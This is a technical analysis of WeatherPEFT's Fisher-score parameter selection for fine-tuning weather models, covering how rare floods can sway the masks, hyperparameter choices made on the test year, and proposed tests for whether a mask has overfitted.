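The rainfall data contain about 7,300 examples, two for each day of ten years. The models made 15 passes through them on eight GPUs, with a batch size of 4. That gives about 3,400 steps if each GPU had its own batch of 4, or 27,000 if 4 was the total. The total number of parameters changed depends on how much of each mask is new. For a 0.1% mask and 3,400 steps, it would be:

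| Share of each mask drawn at random, with the rest fixed | Parameters selected at least once |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 100% | 97% |

Real masks won't divide neatly into fixed and random parts, but modest turnover in the selected parameters is enough to train a large share of the network. The total number of parameters trained could approach that of full fine-tuning.

The optimiser can further increase the number of parameters that change. Cao and colleagues used AdamW, which carries over momentum from earlier batches and shrinks weights slightly at each step. If the code applies the mask to the gradients but not to the final update, parameters outside the mask can still change. The hydrologist can check this by comparing the weights before and after tuning and counting how many differ.

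If most weights changed, WeatherPEFT's match with full fine-tuning on rainfall doesn't show that a small update is enough, and its reported size isn't comparable with LoRA's. The practical savings would also be smaller, because a saved copy of the tuned model has to include every changed weight and the method needs a gradient for every parameter it might select. WeatherPEFT took 8–16% longer to train than LoRA on the three weather tasks.

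### How one event can select a parameter

Suppose the hydrologist scores three parameters on 100 days, including one day from each of five floods. Parameter A has a squared gradient of 1 every day. Parameter B's is 0.01 on 99 days and 400 on one flood day. Parameter C's is 0.01 on the 95 ordinary days and 80 on each flood day.

| Parameter | Fisher score | Score without its highest day |
|---|---|---|
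| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 4.01 | 0.01 |
| C | 4.01 | 3.24 |

A mask that selects two parameters would include B and C, even though B is selected because of a single event and C matters in all five floods. The average doesn't show this difference, but recalculating it without each parameter's highest day does. If the data include several days per flood, the hydrologist should remove the whole flood.

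Selecting parameters for every batch changes how this happens. With batches of four, B outranks A in only one of the 25 batches, the one with the unusual flood, so B trains only on that batch. A fixed mask containing B would also train it on ordinary days, which might correct some of the damage. With a new mask for every batch, the method could select and update B 15 times in 15 passes through the data, each time because of the same flood.

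The score depends heavily on how the code calculates it. The formula averages the squares of the separate gradients, but averaging the gradients first and then squaring the result takes less computation. If all the gradients have the same sign, this shortcut gives A a score of 1 over the 100 days and B only 0.09. It reduces the flood's influence less in small batches, so B still scores about 26 for the batch of four that contains the flood.

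The loss function also affects which parameters are chosen. With squared error, the gradient is proportional to the size of the error. If the model is wrong by 10 centimetres on an ordinary day and 200 centimetres during a flood, a parameter with the same effect on both forecasts has a squared gradient 400 times as large during the flood. With absolute error, the two squared gradients are equal. Cao and colleagues used absolute error for rainfall and squared error for downscaling, so a single badly missed extreme probably has less influence on their rainfall masks than it would on the masks for a river model trained with squared error.

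The original Fisher score averages over outcomes drawn from the model's own forecast, so an observed flood to which the model assigned almost no probability has almost no effect on the score. Cao and colleagues use the observed outcomes instead, which they say is faster and works better. This makes sense if the aim is to correct the model's mistakes, but it also gives rare events and faulty readings more influence.

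A running average would reduce the influence of any one batch. Common optimisers already keep an average of recent squared gradients for each parameter. With a typical setting, a new squared gradient gets a weight of 0.001, so B's 400 would add only 0.4, and parameter A, with its steady value of 1, would stay ahead. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) used this average in place of the Fisher score with BERT, a language model, on nine language-understanding datasets. After full fine-tuning, the researchers used each measure to choose half of the weights to reset to their pretrained values, and the results were extremely similar. The experiment didn't involve rare events, so it is still unknown whether this smoothing improves forecasts of them.

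Selection also has an advantage over LoRA when an event depends on features that are absent from the tuning data. In the two-feature river model, whose tuning floods contain no rain, selection leaves the rain weight at its pretrained value, whereas LoRA shifts it by a random amount.

### What the rainfall scores show about selection

Cao and colleagues tested WeatherPEFT's selection with and without its other component, learned prompts that the method builds from the model's input layer. They also tested two methods that use a fixed mask, Child-Tuning and SAM. SAM comes from *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2022). These are the SEEPS scores for China in 2020, where lower is better:

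| Method | Reported parameters | 12 hours | 24 hours | 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 3.6 million | 0.495 | 0.634 | 0.723 |
| SAM | 3.4 million | 0.421 | 0.598 | 0.704 |
| Child-Tuning | 3.4 million | 0.407 | 0.565 | 0.672 |
| WeatherPEFT, selection alone | 1.3 million | 0.459 | 0.612 | 0.716 |
| WeatherPEFT, prompts alone | 2.1 million | 0.549 | 0.676 | 0.750 |
| WeatherPEFT, both | 3.4 million | 0.368 | 0.515 | 0.615 |

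Updating selected parameters directly seems to suit this task better than LoRA, at least with Cao and colleagues' settings. Child-Tuning beat LoRA by 0.088 at 12 hours with slightly fewer parameters. That doesn't establish that selecting by Fisher score found the right parameters, because a random mask of the same size might have done as well.

The results also don't show that a changing mask is better than a fixed one. Child-Tuning beat WeatherPEFT's selection at all three lead times, but its mask was nearly three times as large. To compare the two fairly, researchers would run WeatherPEFT's selection alone with 3.4 million parameters per batch and report how many parameters each method changed in total.

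Adding selection to other methods improved their scores at 12 hours. LoRA went from 0.495 to 0.446, AdaptFormer from 0.499 to 0.475, and VPT, another prompt method, from 0.522 to 0.395. Each combination also had 1.3 million more trainable parameters than the original method. Prompts and direct updates apparently work well together, but none of these tests paired prompts with a fixed or random mask, so the gain could come from the adaptive choice or simply from being able to change some of the original weights.

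On images, WeatherPEFT lost most of its advantage. It scored 70.7 on the street scenes in bad weather, against 70.1 for LoRA and 70.9 for AdaptFormer. On 19 small image-classification tasks it averaged 74.0%, against 74.5% for LoRA. Cao and colleagues attribute this to their prompts, which depend on varied physical inputs and become nearly constant when every input is an ordinary colour image. The method still selects parameters in that case, so these results suggest that selection without useful prompts does about as well as LoRA.

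Cao and colleagues nonetheless say that selecting which parameters to train captures the tails of the data better than fixed tuning methods do. They cite SEEPS and EECRPS scores, which are weak evidence about extremes, and WeatherPEFT's forecast of the 2020 floods. The flood test used the complete method and included no fixed-mask method for comparison, so it can't isolate the effect of selection.

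### How the researchers chose their settings

Tuning k, the share of parameters to select, can also overfit the test data. Cao and colleagues tried nine values of k on the rainfall task and name no validation year in their appendix. Their scores for 0.1% and 4% exactly match those in the main results, so they compared the values on the test year. They say they used 0.1% to match the size of other methods and 4% to compete with full fine-tuning.

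The lack of a validation year probably makes little difference to the choice of k, because the 12-hour error fell steadily as k rose and no intermediate value did unusually well. At 24 and 36 hours, every value of k from 1.5% upwards did better than full fine-tuning. At 12 hours, only the two largest values did, by at most 0.002.

The length of the prompt is a bigger concern. Cao and colleagues tried six lengths with the 0.1% mask:

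| Prompt length | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEPS at 12 hours | 0.387 | 0.368 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.381 | 0.376 |

WeatherPEFT uses a length of 20, which had the best (lowest) score of the six tested, 0.368. The scores show no trend with length, and they have an average of 0.381 and a standard deviation of 0.011. If length made no difference and the scores varied randomly by that amount, the best of six would be about 0.367 on average. Much of 20's lead over the other lengths could therefore be luck. With the average score instead, WeatherPEFT would still beat Child-Tuning, but by 0.026 rather than 0.039.

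Cao and colleagues may have chosen these settings on other data before running the comparisons. A cleaner procedure would reserve 2019, the last year of tuning data, for choosing k, γ and the prompt length, then use the test year, 2020, only once. For extremes, the reserved year also has to contain enough independent events, because settings that do best on one flood may be wrong for the next.

### Why selection may not overfit

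A small mask limits how much a model can change, which should limit overfitting. *Raise a Child in Large Language Model* makes this argument for Child-Tuning. *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* gives it a mathematical form. With probability 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √[(C² + 24Cρ²/(Λ + 2(1 − p))) / (2nδ)]

Here R is the expected error on new data, R̂ is the error on the tuning data, n is the number of examples and p is the share of parameters that training can change. C and ρ are constants, and Λ depends on the shape of the loss. Reducing p makes the square root smaller, which lowers the bound on the gap between R̂ and R. According to the paper, R̂ may rise if too few trainable parameters remain to fit the data, so the error on new data should fall at first as p increases, then rise.

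Mask size barely affects the formula over the range that Cao and colleagues used. Reducing p from 4% to 0.1% raises 2(1 − p) from 1.92 to 1.998, which lowers the square root by at most 2%. The bound also has no term for how the tuning data influenced the choice of parameters. If the mask changes at every batch, p should arguably be the fraction of parameters changed over the whole of training, which could be most of the network.

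The choice of mask can also hold information. Selecting 1.26 million parameters out of 1.26 billion takes about 14 million bits to specify, or 11 bits per selected parameter, while models often store a parameter's value in 16 bits. This is an upper limit, because selecting by Fisher scores can produce far fewer masks than are possible. Still, counting only the trained values understates how much the method can adapt to the tuning data.

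Generalisation depends on which parameters are trained as well as how many. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) derives a generalisation bound for the complete tuned model, including the pretrained weights, the update and the interaction between them. It builds on an earlier bound that covered only the update, with the pretrained weights held fixed. Two masks that select the same number of parameters can therefore carry different risks if one changes weights that the pretrained model relies on for unfamiliar events.

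Letting extremes influence the mask can also help. A flood produces large gradients because the model forecasts it badly, and the parameters with the largest gradients may be the ones that need correcting. Parameter C in the earlier example had a squared gradient of 80 in every flood. A mask calculated on ordinary days would leave it out, although changing it could improve forecasts of future floods. Keeping parameters like C while excluding those like B requires evidence from more than one event.

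### Testing whether a mask has overfitted

Five tests can help separate useful selection from overfitting. In all of them, the hydrologist should use the same starting weights, ordinary days and number of training steps, but tune the learning rate for each kind of mask.

| Test | Sign of overfitting | Sign of useful selection |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask of equal size | Random mask does better on a withheld flood | Fisher mask does better there |
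| Mask from ordinary days only | Leaving out floods improves the withheld forecast | Leaving out floods makes it worse |
| Masks from two halves of the floods | The parameters that floods add rarely match | Many of them match |
| Masks swapped between floods | Each mask helps mainly with its own flood | A swapped mask works about as well |
| Separate floods for selecting, tuning and testing | The advantage of selection disappears | The advantage remains |

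For a fixed Fisher mask, the random mask should have the same number of parameters in each layer. Otherwise the test confuses the choice of layers with the choice of parameters within them. For a method like WeatherPEFT, the hydrologist needs two random controls. One draws a new mask for every batch, and the other limits the random draws so that the total number of parameters changed during training matches WeatherPEFT's. If only the first control does as well as WeatherPEFT, training many parameters matters more than choosing particular ones.

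The ordinary-days test leaves out floods when choosing the mask but still uses them in tuning, so the result isn't simply due to having less flood data. These invented errors, in centimetres, show three possible outcomes. In each pair, the first number is the error on the floods used in tuning and the second is the error on the withheld flood.

| Mask | If selection overfits | If floods improve selection | If the choice hardly matters |
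|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher scores from all days | 20 / 70 | 30 / 40 | 35 / 55 |
| Fisher scores from ordinary days | 35 / 55 | 45 / 60 | 36 / 54 |
| Random | 40 / 60 | 50 / 65 | 35 / 56 |

In the first outcome, the mask from all days fits the tuning floods best but does worst on the new flood. In the second, it does best on both the tuning floods and the new one. The third would be a reason to use the random mask, which takes the least compute.

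The overlap test is easy to misread because some parameters score highly on every kind of day. Suppose each mask has 1,000 parameters, and 800 of them also appear in the mask from ordinary days. If the masks from the two halves of the floods share those 800 and another ten, their overlap is 81%. But of the 200 parameters that floods added to each mask, only ten, or 5%, are shared. The 5% is the figure to report, alongside the overlap expected by chance. If the mask changes at every batch, the hydrologist can count how often each parameter appears in the masks for flood batches and compare the most frequent ones between the two halves.

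Two masks with little overlap may lead to equally good forecasts, because large networks have many parameters that can do similar jobs. Low overlap therefore doesn't prove that a mask is harmful. To test for harm directly, the hydrologist calculates one mask from flood A and another from flood B, uses each mask to tune a separate model on flood B, and tests both models on flood C. If the model tuned with B's mask fits flood B much better than the other model but predicts flood C no better, the extra fit is specific to flood B. If the model tuned with A's mask does badly on both B and C, floods A and B may have different causes, such as snowmelt and rain.

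Keeping the stages completely separate requires different floods for each. With five floods, the hydrologist could use two to calculate the mask, two for tuning and one for testing, which allows 30 arrangements. The hydrologist could then repeat each arrangement with the mask calculated from the two tuning floods instead. If the repeat performs much better on the tuning floods but not on the test flood, reusing the floods has made selection look more successful than it is. Choosing k would require another withheld flood. All 30 arrangements use the same five floods, so even a consistent result would be weak evidence.

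Researchers have published versions of only the first test, mostly on language tasks. *Fishers for Free?* includes random masks as a baseline, and Ben-Zaken and colleagues found in 2021 that tuning a random sample of parameters did about four points worse than bias tuning. On long-tailed images, Shi and colleagues trained a small arbitrary share of CLIP's parameters and came within 1.4 points of LoRA on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT, but they didn't compare it with a Fisher mask. Ren and colleagues ran the closest test on extreme weather. Their cyclone method barely improved forecasts when they chose its target features at random, but it selects internal features, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Fisher masks. Neither these papers nor the one by Cao and colleagues report the other four tests on extreme events.

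Researchers could start with the overlap test, which would take the least compute because it needs gradients but only a little training of the new output layer. Using the ten years of rainfall over China, they could calculate one mask from the heaviest storms in odd years and another from those in even years, then remove the parameters that are also selected for ordinary days. If the remaining parameters in the two masks barely overlap, the swap test, which takes more compute, would show whether the mismatch harms forecasts of new storms.
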